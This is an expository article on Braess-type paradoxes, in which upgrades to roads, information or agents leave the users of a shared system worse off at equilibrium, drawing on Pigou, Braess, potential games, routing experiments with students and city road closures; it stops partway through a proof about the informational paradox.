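# When Upgrading Every Agent Makes All of Them Worse Off: Braess-Type Paradoxes from Road Networks to AI Agents

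## Before 1968: selfish choice, equilibrium and what counts as an upgrade

A Braess-type paradox occurs when an improvement that would help any single user of a shared system leaves the users worse off once they have all adjusted to it. It is named after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who in 1968 described a road network in which opening a new road lengthens every driver's journey. Researchers have since looked for the same effect among trading systems, AI agents and drivers who use navigation apps. The ideas needed to describe it are older than Braess's network, and most of them appear in a two-road example that the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920.

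### Pigou's two roads

Suppose that 1,000 drivers make the same trip each morning and can choose between two roads. The first is wide but long, and always takes 1 minute. The second is direct but narrow, and takes x/1000 of a minute when x drivers use it. Nobody can lose by taking the second road, since it takes 1 minute even with all 1,000 drivers on it and less with fewer. So they all take it, and each spends 1 minute. If half of them were sent down the first road instead, those 500 would still need 1 minute, but the 500 on the second road would need only 30 seconds. The average would fall to 45 seconds, and nobody's trip would be longer.

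The gap comes from a cost that the drivers on the narrow road put on one another. Each additional driver adds a thousandth of a minute to the trip of everyone else there. When the road is nearly full, those thousandths add up to about a minute, and the driver who causes the delay bears almost none of it. Economists call this an externality: a cost or benefit that an agent's choice brings to others and that the agent does not take into account. (An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices, such as a driver, a firm or a program.)

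Calculus gives the split with the lowest total travel time. If c(x) is the travel time on a road with x users, their total time is x·c(x), and one more user raises it by c(x) + x·c′(x). Here c(x) is the newcomer's own time and x·c′(x) is the externality. On the narrow road both equal x/1000, so one more driver adds 2x/1000 minutes to the total. Total time is lowest when this equals the 1 minute that the same driver would add on the wide road, at x = 500. Drivers who consider only their own time compare x/1000 with 1 minute, so they keep choosing the narrow road until x = 1,000. In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) extends the rule to whole networks. Under mild conditions on the travel-time functions, total time is lowest when one more user would add the same amount to it on every route in use between two points, and no less on any unused route.

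The social cost is the sum of all agents' costs. In the example, it is 1,000 minutes when the drivers choose for themselves and 750 when they split evenly. The social optimum is the outcome with the lowest social cost that a planner directing every agent could reach, which here is the even split. The ratio of the two totals, 4/3, is this network's price of anarchy, a measure that computer scientists introduced in 1999.

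Pigou gave none of these numbers. His original passage is a few sentences about carts and the "trouble" of driving them. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou was using the roads to illustrate a claim about industry in general, not writing about traffic policy. He claimed that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much and should pay a tax. The American economist Frank Knight attacked the claim in 1924, and Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition of the book. The example came back in the 1950s, when transport economists needed a model of congestion on roads that mostly have no owner. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, still uses it to teach the subject.

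### Equilibrium, with many small agents or a few large ones

An equilibrium, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, is a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Wardrop stated a version for networks with very many small users, in which every route in use takes equally long and every unused route is slower. Modern definitions also allow an unused route to take equally long, as the empty road does in Pigou's example. Wardrop thought this outcome likely, since drivers would keep switching until nobody could gain by it. Wardrop's alternative, the lowest possible average journey time, is the social optimum.

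A Wardrop equilibrium treats traffic as a fluid, with each driver so small a part of it that one driver's switch changes nobody's travel time. Games of this kind are called non-atomic. In an atomic game the agents are countable and each one's choice affects travel times, as when three freight companies each route a third of the trucks. The distinction determines whether a before-and-after comparison makes sense. Roughgarden proves that every non-atomic routing game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria have the same social cost, so there is a single equilibrium cost before an upgrade and a single one after it.

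Atomic games have no such guarantee. Pigou's example has more than one equilibrium if its 1,000 drivers are counted individually. With 999 drivers on the narrow road and one on the wide road, the lone driver has no reason to switch because the trip would still take a full minute. The social cost is then about 999 minutes instead of 1,000. That difference is trivial, but in games with a few large players it can be big enough to change whether an upgrade counts as harmful.

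### What an upgrade is, and why it cannot hurt an agent acting alone

An upgrade is a change that would help an agent if all others kept behaving as before. It can give the agent more options, as when a city opens a new bridge, or more information, as when a driver hears about a jam before setting out. It can also let the agent optimize faster or more exactly, as when a new trading program reprices a thousand times a second instead of once a minute. The last kind is better equipment, such as a faster truck or a wider road.

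None of this can harm a rational agent that has no other agents to consider, because it can leave an unwanted option unused. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same point about information in 1954, in a passage quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

There is also a proof, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 version back to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. One of Hosiasson's examples, from 1931, is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where pictures are possible only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 if the day is fine and −6 if it rains, and the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, the photographer goes and expects to gain 2. With a free and perfect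 forecast, the photographer goes only if the day will be fine and expects to gain 5.

In general, let f(j,k) be the payoff of act j when the observation is k, weighted by probability. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The left side is the value of picking the best act separately for each possible observation, and the right side is the value of picking one act for all of them. The two are equal only if the same act is best for every possible observation.

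The proof assumes that the information is free, that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that it then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. Wheeler argues that the principle can fail even for a lone agent if that agent holds a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. This exception doesn't depend on other people, whereas the harm in a Braess-type paradox does.

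### Why an upgrade can hurt in a game

Other agents respond to an upgrade, or to the expectation of its effects. A small game by the economist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler works through, isolates the mechanism. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 2 can play safe or bet on one of the states, while Player 1 can trust Player 2 or stay guarded. Osborne leaves one number in the payoffs open. With that number at 0.2 they are as follows, Player 1's payoff first:

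| | Player 2 plays safe | Player 2 bets on the right state | Player 2 bets on the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 stays guarded | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, a bet is right half the time. When Player 1 trusts, Player 2 earns an average of 1.5 by betting and 2 by playing safe. When Player 1 is guarded, Player 2 earns an average of 0.3 by betting and 0.4 by playing safe. So Player 2 plays safe, Player 1 trusts, and both earn 2.

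Player 2 now learns the state, and Player 1 knows that Player 2 has learned it. Player 2 can always bet correctly, and betting beats playing safe whatever Player 1 does. Player 1 expects the bet and stays guarded, so Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 0.6.

The information meets the definition of an upgrade, because Player 2's payoff would have risen from 2 to 3 if Player 1 had kept trusting. Savage's remedy is no longer available, because Player 2 cannot credibly promise to ignore what it knows. Player 2 would benefit from the same information if it received it in secret, so the harm depends on Player 1 knowing that Player 2 has it.

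The amount of information can also matter. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyzes games in which one player can buy a chance of seeing the opponent's move. In one of them, a little cheap information helps the buyer, but past a threshold more information hurts the buyer because the opponent switches to a safer strategy to avoid being exploited.

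*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) proves that in almost any game, some small change to what a player can observe gives that player less information and a higher expected payoff. The theorem allows the change to take any form, but real upgrades come in particular forms. The result therefore shows that harm from better information is possible in nearly every game, but not how often a given sensor, app or forecast will cause it.

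### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that selfish choice makes a system perform badly may mean that its equilibrium is worse than the social optimum, that its equilibrium got worse after an upgrade, or that the agents never settle at an equilibrium.

Pigou's example shows only that the equilibrium is worse than the optimum, not that an upgrade can do harm. Suppose the wide road came first, so that everyone takes 1 minute. When the narrow road opens, everyone moves to it and still takes 1 minute, so the new road makes nobody better or worse off.

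Improving a road can likewise fail to shorten anyone's trip. Suppose the narrow road takes x/500 minutes when x drivers use it. Then 500 drivers use it, 500 use the wide road, and every trip takes 1 minute. If the narrow road is widened so that it takes x/800 minutes, another 300 drivers move over, and every trip still takes 1 minute. Drivers gain only once the road can carry all 1,000 of them in less than a minute. McDonald calls this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, after Pigou, Knight and the economist Anthony Downs, who proposed in 1962 that widening a busy expressway does not reduce rush-hour congestion.

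There is good evidence for something close to Downs's law. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that driving on interstate highways in US metropolitan areas increases in proportion to the length of highway lanes, so extra lanes are unlikely to relieve congestion. But some of the added driving is new trips, which people presumably value, so equally slow traffic does not prove that the lanes were worthless or harmful.

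Osborne's game and Braess's network, by contrast, each have an equilibrium that gets worse after an upgrade. Opening a new road cannot make the social optimum worse, because a planner can always leave the road empty. So if the equilibrium gets worse, it must now be worse than the optimum. But an equilibrium that is worse than the optimum may not have been any better before the upgrade.

Agents can also fail to settle into an equilibrium, even when that equilibrium is the best possible outcome. If Pigou's wide road is replaced with a second narrow one, each road takes x/1000 of a minute. At equilibrium, the drivers split evenly and each trip takes 30 seconds, which is also the social optimum. But if all the drivers start on one road, they may notice that the other was empty and all switch the next day. They could repeat this forever, with every trip taking a full minute. Slower switching would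 fix this, while a toll or a road closure would not address the cause. In some games, no stable choice of routes exists. Roughgarden gives a four-node network with two players, one with twice as much traffic as the other, in which each must send all its traffic along a single route. Whatever routes they choose, at least one of them would gain by changing.

### Whose welfare counts

A Braess-type paradox is defined as an upgrade that leads to a worse equilibrium for the agents themselves. On Pigou's roads, that nearly means a worse equilibrium for society, since the drivers are almost everyone affected. In markets, an equilibrium can be worse for the agents without being worse for society.

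Bertschinger and colleagues use the example of two firms that make the same product and each choose how much to produce. Suppose that each unit costs 3 to make and that buyers will take a total of Q units at a price of 15 − Q. If neither firm sees the other's decision, each makes 4 units. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before deciding, the leader, knowing this, raises its output to 6, and the follower does best by making 3. The last row of the table adds a case where the firms compete only on price and undercut each other until the price equals cost. The buyers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they actually pay.

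| | Price | Profits | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm sees the other's output | 7 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| The follower sees the leader's output | 6 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Both firms sell at cost | 3 | 0 and 0 | 72 | 72 |

Better information cuts the follower's profit by almost half and lowers the two firms' joint profit from 32 to 27. Society as a whole gains, because buyers get more of the good at a lower price. The combined gain to buyers and sellers is highest when both firms sell at cost, which is also when the firms are worst off.

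Jamison and Karlan, in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested a version of this with people. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the bid, two bidders who value the item equally, and know it, should bid away their whole profit. Bidders who do not know each other's valuations should bid less and keep some profit. As predicted, the bidders without the information earned more in the experiment. However, whatever a winning bidder gives up by bidding higher goes to the seller, so the information may not look harmful once the seller's gain is counted along with the bidders' losses.

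The question also arises for Pigou's roads once somebody owns one of them. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, answered Pigou by arguing that a private owner would charge the fee that brings use down to the socially best level. (Salant and Seegert (2018), in *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited*, show that this generally fails when two or more owners set tolls on competing roads.) In the example with 1,000 drivers, the owner of the narrow road earns most from a toll worth 30 seconds of a driver's time. Half the drivers then stay on the wide road and spend 1 minute. The other half drive for 30 seconds and pay a toll worth another 30. Social cost falls from 1,000 minutes to 750, but every driver is exactly as well off as before, because the owner collects the entire saving in tolls.

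## 1968 to 2009: Braess's new road and the tests of it

Pigou's second road neither helped nor harmed its users, but Braess found a network in which a new road lengthens every trip. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, while the road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the wide 45-minute road runs from Start to B, and the narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes, runs from B to End.

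With only these four roads, the drivers split evenly. Each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and a driver who switched routes would arrive a fraction of a second later.

### How a free shortcut costs everyone 15 minutes

Suppose the city opens a road from A to B, so short that crossing it takes no time. The first driver to use it reaches A in 20 minutes, crosses to B and needs another 20.01 minutes to reach End. That trip takes 40.01 minutes instead of 65, so others follow. Once all 2,000 drivers on the A side cross over, all 4,000 drivers share the narrow road from B to End. The A-side drivers' trip now takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes, still 5 minutes less than before. The 2,000 drivers on the B side, who have changed nothing, now need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes. They can reach B in 20 minutes through A instead of 45, so they switch too. All 4,000 drivers then use both narrow roads, and every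 trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

No driver can save time by switching routes alone. A trip using either wide road, from A to End or from Start to B, would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. If 1,000 drivers agreed to give up the shortcut and split evenly between the two old routes, they would still need 80 minutes each, while the 3,000 who kept using it would need only 70.

In this example the shortcut is the best choice whatever the others do, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with everyone on it, and the wide alternative always takes 45. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. However, as Gisches and Rapoport (2010) point out in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, a prisoner's dilemma played once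 has an inefficient equilibrium, while Braess's result concerns a change to the network. The old network is like a prisoner's dilemma in which neither suspect can confess, and adding the shortcut is like letting them confess.

Braess's own network has the same shape, but no route in it is best in all circumstances. In the 1968 article, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, the travel time with x units of traffic is 10x on the narrow roads, 50 + x on the wide ones and 10 + x on the connecting road. With 6 units of traffic and no connecting road, every trip takes 83 units of time. When the connecting road is added, the traffic splits equally among the three routes and every trip takes 92.

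A planner might still want the shortcut, because total travel time for the 4,000 drivers is lowest when 500 of them use it. The average trip then falls from 65 minutes to 64.7, but those 500 drivers take 45 minutes while everyone else takes 67.5. Braess avoided this conflict by judging a traffic pattern by its slowest trip, and by that standard it is best if no one uses the shortcut.

### The quantity that selfish drivers minimize

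Drivers can settle at 80 minutes instead of switching routes forever because the network is a congestion game, in which agents choose among shared resources and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal defined these games in 1973 and proved that each has an equilibrium. His proof relies on a number, now called the potential, that falls whenever an agent changes its choice to reduce its own delay.

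Let cₑ(k) be the cost to each user of resource e when it has k users, and let xₑ be the number it actually has. In this notation, the social cost is

C = Σₑ xₑ·cₑ(xₑ).

The potential is

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)].

When a driver leaves a road with x users, Φ loses the term c(x), the time the driver was spending there. When the driver joins another road as its y-th user, Φ gains the term c(y), the time the driver will now spend there. So a switch that saves a driver 5 minutes lowers Φ by 5, whatever it does to everyone else. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when they gain, Φ falls with every switch. Since there are only finitely many ways to distribute drivers over routes, they must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

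Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten had published the version for fluid traffic in 1956, with an integral in place of the sum. Braess arrived at it independently. In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a set of slides from 2006, he recalls that he had just moved from theoretical physics to mathematics and did not know their book or Wardrop's research, and adds "Lucky for me!" Games with such a function have been called potential games since a 1996 paper by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley.

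In the example with 4,000 drivers, a narrow road with T users adds T²/200 to the potential and T²/100 to the social cost. A wide road adds 45 per driver to both. If traffic is a fluid, the totals in minutes are:

| | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut, 2,000 drivers on each side | 220,000 | 260,000 |
| Shortcut open, only the drivers on the A side cross | 190,000 | 290,000 |
| Shortcut open, everyone crosses | 160,000 | 320,000 |

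Each wave of switching lowers the potential by 30,000 and raises the social cost by the same amount. The potential includes all the fixed travel time but only half of the congestion, so drivers who jointly minimize it crowd onto the roads that congest.

Milchtaich (2006) notes in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* that the equilibrium is socially optimal when the travel time on every road has the form a·xᵇ, where x is the road's traffic and b is the same for all roads. The potential is then a fixed fraction of the total travel time, so the same traffic pattern minimizes both. The paradox therefore requires roads that respond differently to traffic, such as narrow roads that clog and wide ones that do not.

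Braess noticed in 1968 that the potential depends on two drivers on the same road delaying each other equally. A truck delays a car more than the car delays the truck, so with several classes of vehicle the equilibrium generally no longer minimizes any single quantity.

### How much traffic, what kind of network, and how often

The same shortcut can be useful, harmful or irrelevant, depending on how many people drive:

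| Drivers | Minutes without the shortcut | Minutes with it | Drivers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The shortcut does harm only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Eric Pas and Shari Principio showed in 1997 that Braess's own network also has such a range, from about 2.6 to 8.9 units of traffic. *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (Nagurney, 2010) derives a formula for the upper end. It proves that in networks with linear travel times, and under some further assumptions about which routes are in use, there is always a higher level of traffic at which drivers abandon the harmful road. This is not much comfort to a planner, because the harm stops only when the narrow roads are so slow that nobody wants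 to use two of them in one trip, and the money spent on the shortcut is still wasted.

These calculations hold the number of trips fixed. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, lets people stay at home when travel gets slower. In one version of Braess's network, the new road raises the travel time per trip from 70.14 to 80.00 and cuts traffic from 3.66 units to 3.33. Levinson tried 143 combinations of demand settings and found the paradox in 97 of them, and trips fell in all 97. This fall follows from the assumption that people travel less when trips take longer. A harmful road should therefore reduce traffic somewhat, whereas an ordinary useful road attracts new traffic.

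Milchtaich proves that a network with one origin and one destination can exhibit the paradox, for some choice of travel times, if and only if it is not series-parallel. A series-parallel network can be built from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Braess's four-node network is the simplest network that cannot be built this way, because routes could cross its middle road in either direction, and every other such network contains a copy of it. The theorem assumes that all users take the same time to travel a given road under the same traffic. When their times differ, the paradox can also occur in some series-parallel networks.

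An equilibrium can be bad for everyone even in a network where Braess's paradox is impossible. Milchtaich's example is a seaside town with two beaches. The North Beach is close but crowds quickly, and the South Beach is farther away. All visitors go to the North Beach on both Saturday and Sunday, at a cost of 4 each. If half went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, the cost would be 3.5 each. The network is series-parallel, so no entry fee or obstruction at either beach can make everyone better off.

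Estimates of how common the paradox is seem to contradict one another. In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983), Richard Steinberg and Willard Zangwill concluded that adding a route to a network is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is almost certain in a class of large random networks. But in *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks* (2018), Zverovich drew random travel times for the four-node network and found the paradox in at most about 10 percent of typical cases, and in 6 percent with values suited to motorways and main roads.

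Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Valiant and Roughgarden show that closing some set of roads would help at some level of traffic. Someone who can choose both the roads and the traffic level after inspecting the whole network has many chances to find such a case. Zverovich asks about one particular road, which is closer to the decision a city faces. Even the 6 percent figure overstates the city's risk in one respect, because it includes every network in which the paradox appears at any level of traffic, not only at the level the city has.

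Finding the harmful roads is also hard. According to *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, Roughgarden proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably find even a roughly optimal set of roads to keep open. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP.

### Students on the new road

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose routes as the equilibrium predicts. In the first experiment in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, groups of 18 students chose routes through a network of Braess's shape, a design that researchers have since reused with language models. Each of the two original routes had a narrow road, which cost each user 10 points per person on it, and a wide road, which cost a fixed 210. In equilibrium, nine players take each route, at a cost of 300 each. When a free link joins the routes, all 18 use it to take both narrow roads,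 at a cost of 360 each. Players received 420 points per round and kept whatever was left, so the predicted earnings were 120 without the link and 60 with it.

Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three groups played in the opposite order. After every round, the players learned how many people had taken each route. By the 40th round with the link, every player in all six groups was using it, according to the summary in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007). This happened in both orders, even though the students who started without the link had just spent 40 rounds earning about twice as much on the old routes.

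Travel costs rose by 20 percent, but earnings fell by 50 percent because the experimenters subtracted those costs from a fixed sum. The choice of route is therefore stronger evidence than the fall in earnings.

Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan, giving them 400 points per round. In the control groups, average earnings fell from 95.5 points to 46.5 when the link opened, compared with a predicted fall from 100 to 40. Three other conditions gave similar results, and all 144 players earned less with the link than without it. When the researchers removed the link, average earnings returned to about 96.

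They also asked the players which network they would prefer. Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 wanted it, but after 40 rounds with it, only 10 did. So the players had learned that the link was bad for them, yet nearly all of them had kept using it. The theory predicts this, since a player who avoids the link alone does not stop the others from using it, as a vote to close it would.

Gisches and Rapoport made the network harder to figure out, with four original routes and two added links. They also had the players start with the links in place, so that nobody could learn the old routes first. In the last ten rounds, players chose the new routes 83 to 88 percent of the time. Over all rounds, the ten groups earned averages of roughly 57 to 63 points with the links and 91 to 93 without them. In half the groups, players learned only how many people had used their own roads. These players took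 longer to converge on the new routes and earned 11 percent more than the fully informed players while the links were open.

Rapoport took part in all of these studies, but Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2007), working independently of him, also found in *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows* that payoffs fell after a Braess-type improvement. Their players stayed close to equilibrium overall but departed from it in systematic ways, and a simple model of learning from rewards reproduced the pattern. The loss therefore does not require players to calculate the equilibrium.

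Another experiment, *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, used a network in which sharing some roads makes them cheaper, as when passengers split a fare. Without the extra link, players reached the best equilibrium in nine of ten sessions. With it, many players moved to the new route and travel costs rose by an average of 37 percent. The authors attribute the increase to a failure to coordinate, which is a different problem from having no good equilibrium.

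In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a network that has the paradox. The experiments established that people will choose routes that leave them all worse off, even with real money at stake and plenty of practice. Traffic data are needed to determine whether cities contain such networks.

### Seoul, New York and Stuttgart

Writers often cite three street closures as proof that the paradox occurs on real roads. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) write in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* that researchers have observed it in New York, Boston and Seoul. The Boston case is a calculation. In 2008 Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong modeled a network of 246 road links there and identified streets whose closure would shorten the predicted travel times, but nobody closed the streets to check. Gisches and Rapoport describe the field evidence as "mostly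 anecdotal", and the details support that description.

The Stuttgart story is the oldest. New roads in the city center are supposed to have made traffic no better until the city closed one section again. Gisches and Rapoport trace it to a postscript that the transport researcher J. D. Murchland wrote in 1970. Murchland was passing on a remark by the mathematician Walter Knödel that major road improvements in the center had failed to bring the expected benefits. Disappointing benefits are also what Pigou's model and Downs's law predict, and neither involves a Braess-type paradox. (Knödel was close to the discovery: Braess began studying traffic after hearing about Knödel's work at a talk in Münster.)

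New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in April 1990, and the expected traffic jam did not come. That December, *The New York Times* ran an article headlined "What if they closed 42d Street and nobody noticed?" But Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year and drivers knew about the closure in advance, so we cannot tell from that one unusual day whether the closure improved routing or people stayed away.

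Seoul permanently closed the Cheonggye Expressway in 2003 and demolished it to restore the stream underneath, and traffic around the city sped up. In July 2004, while that work was still under way, Seoul also reorganized its bus network, added bus lanes in the middle of major roads and integrated bus and subway fares. Any of these changes could have reduced car traffic, so we cannot tell from citywide speeds alone how much of the gain, if any, came from drivers losing the expressway as a shortcut.

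Levinson's result offers a way to tell the explanations apart. If closing a road speeds up traffic by Braess's mechanism, trips take less time, so people should make more of them. To check this, a city would need to count trips as well as measure speeds. In Rouen, France, a fire put a bridge out of use in 2012. Over the next two years, drivers used the other bridges more, but the total number of cars crossing the river fell. People ordinarily respond this way when a trip becomes harder, whereas the paradox would have led to more crossings.

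## 1971 to 2020: better-informed drivers who all arrive later

Braess's new road harms drivers because they all know about it. If a shortcut already exists but few drivers have heard of it, telling the rest can do the same damage as building it. This upgrades the drivers rather than the road network. Economists had found earlier, outside the study of traffic, that information can hurt the people who receive it.

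### Information that harms its recipients

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that a public forecast can destroy insurance. Suppose two farmers live in different valleys, and each year rain falls on only one valley, with equal chances. The farmer with rain harvests 100 sacks of grain and the other harvests none. If x sacks are worth √x to a farmer, each extra sack adds less value, so both gain by agreeing in advance to share. Each then gets 50 sacks, worth about 7.1. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who expects rain refuses. Each farmer then has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, worth 5 on average. A farmer who got the forecast in secret could gain by agreeing to share only when his own valley would be dry, for an average of about 8.5.

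Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir asked in 1990 how an outsider could profit from information that matters to the players of a game. Sometimes the players would pay the outsider to keep quiet. Suppose a dealer draws a card from a deck that is half red and half black. Player 1 names a color, and Player 2 hears it and then names one. If they name the same color, each gets 2. If they differ, the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Player 2 names the opposite color and each gets 3 on average. When Player 1 has seen the card and Player 2 knows this, Player 1's best choice is to name the true color. Player 2 then repeats it, and each gets 2.

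In both examples, as in Osborne's game, the harm depends on what people know about one another's information. On the road, however, the extra traffic slows drivers down whether or not they know what other drivers have learned.

Traffic planners had high hopes for giving drivers better information, and a US national program made it the centerpiece of its benefits evaluation, according to *Route choice and advanced traveler information systems*. In the model that De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) present in *Does Providing Information to Drivers Reduce Traffic Congestion?*, commuters choose when to leave for work and which of two routes to take, and each route's capacity varies unpredictably. Telling every driver the exact capacities lowers expected travel costs. Imperfect information may not, because it can lead drivers to change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion. Arnott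 (1992), in *Information and Usage of Congestible Facilities Under Free Access*, likewise found that perfect information is better than none, but that imperfect information can do harm by making people arrive at the same time.

Better information also helps only under certain conditions in fishing, where companies can crowd one another at the best spots. Englander, Karp and Simon (2025), in *The Value of Information in a Congested Fishery*, work out when more precise signals about the densest fish stock raise welfare.

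### When only some drivers know about the shortcut

On Braess's network, even exact information can do harm. In the version with 4,000 drivers, each trip takes 65 minutes without the shortcut and 80 minutes when everyone uses it. Suppose the shortcut has always been there, but only k drivers have an app that shows it.

These upgraded drivers always take both narrow roads, which is still the best choice whatever the others do. The other 4,000 − k drivers split evenly between the two old routes, so half of them use each narrow road. Each narrow road therefore carries

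k + (4,000 − k)/2 = 2,000 + k/2

drivers and takes 20 + k/200 minutes. An upgraded driver uses two narrow roads and needs 40 + k/100 minutes. Everyone else uses one narrow road and one wide road, and needs 65 + k/200 minutes. The difference is 25 − k/200 minutes. It shrinks from 25 minutes for the first driver who upgrades to 5 minutes for the last, so upgrading always pays.

To get the average trip, multiply each time by the number of drivers who need it, add the two products and divide by 4,000:

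average = 65 − k/800 + k²/800,000.

This is lowest at k = 500 and returns to 65 at k = 1,000.

| Upgraded drivers | Minutes for them | Minutes for everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Drivers without the app lose time from the start. Until 500 drivers have it, each new user saves more time than all the others lose combined. The first user saves 25 minutes and delays each of the others by about 0.3 seconds, which adds up to 20 minutes. The last user saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40 minutes.

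Beyond 1,000 users, the average trip takes longer than the 65 minutes it took before anyone had the app, but users' own trips are still shorter than that. Their trips reach 65 minutes at 2,500 users, and beyond that point every driver is worse off than if the app did not exist. Beyond 3,000 users, drivers without the app need over 80 minutes, so they would be better off if everyone had it.

A small trial would not reveal this. If 500 drivers used the app, their trips would fall from 65 minutes to 45 and the average trip would get slightly shorter. Comparing users with non-users would also favor the app at every stage, even when both groups are slower than before.

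Whether upgrading helps also depends on how many people do it together. If 2,000 drivers have the app, the other 2,000 take 75 minutes. Any one of those others could save 15 minutes by installing it alone, but if all 2,000 install it, each takes 80 minutes, 5 more than before.

### The informational Braess paradox

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) developed a general theory of such cases in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. They divide drivers into groups and give each group an information set, the roads it knows. Drivers can use only routes made up entirely of roads they know. In an information-constrained equilibrium, no driver knows a quicker route than the one they take.

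Such an equilibrium always exists. As on an ordinary network, it minimizes the potential, but only among the traffic patterns that the information sets allow. If there are several, each group's trip time is the same in all of them.

The informational Braess paradox occurs when one group of drivers learns of more roads, the other groups learn nothing new, and that group's own trips get longer. The 2,000 late users of the app are an example. Delays to other groups do not count, so the first 500 users do not produce the paradox even though they slow everyone else down. Braess's original paradox is the special case in which all drivers belong to one group.

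The informational version can also occur where Braess's cannot. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example that can be restated in minutes and thousands of drivers. A direct road runs from Start to End, and drivers can also go through a town that has two roads in and two roads out. With x thousand drivers, the times are:

| Road | Minutes | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 10x | Both groups |
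| North road into town | 5x | Group 2 |
| South road into town | 7.5 + 10x | Group 1 |
| North road out of town | 40x/3 | Group 1 |
| South road out of town | 20 | Group 2 |

Group 1 has 3,250 drivers, of whom 2,500 take the direct road and 750 go through town. All 1,000 drivers in Group 2 go through town. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

Group 1 now learns of the north road into town, and 1,500 of its drivers use it. This slows the north road, so Group 2 moves to the direct road, which then carries 2,750 drivers instead of 2,500. Every trip now takes 27.5 minutes, including Group 1's. This network is series-parallel, so by Milchtaich's theorem a new road that everyone knows about could not have made everyone's trip longer.

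Acemoglu and colleagues call a network linearly independent if every route has at least one road that belongs to no other route. They prove that the informational paradox cannot occur in a network made of linearly independent parts joined end to end, whatever the travel times and information sets. In every other network, some combination of travel times and information sets produces it. The paradox cannot occur in the town alone, which is one pair of parallel roads followed by another. It can occur once the direct road is added, because the network can no longer be divided into parts joined end to end, and each route through town shares both of its roads with other routes.

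The proof that these networks are safe works by contradiction. The assumption is that, in one linearly independent part, the newly informed drivers end up with longer trips. A route is "slowed" if it takes longer than before. Every driver who lost time must have been on a slowed route before the change, because otherwise they could have stayed on it and lost nothing. No driver who avoided a loss can be on a slowed route afterward, because such a driver learned nothing new, so they already knew the route and could have used it when it was quicker.

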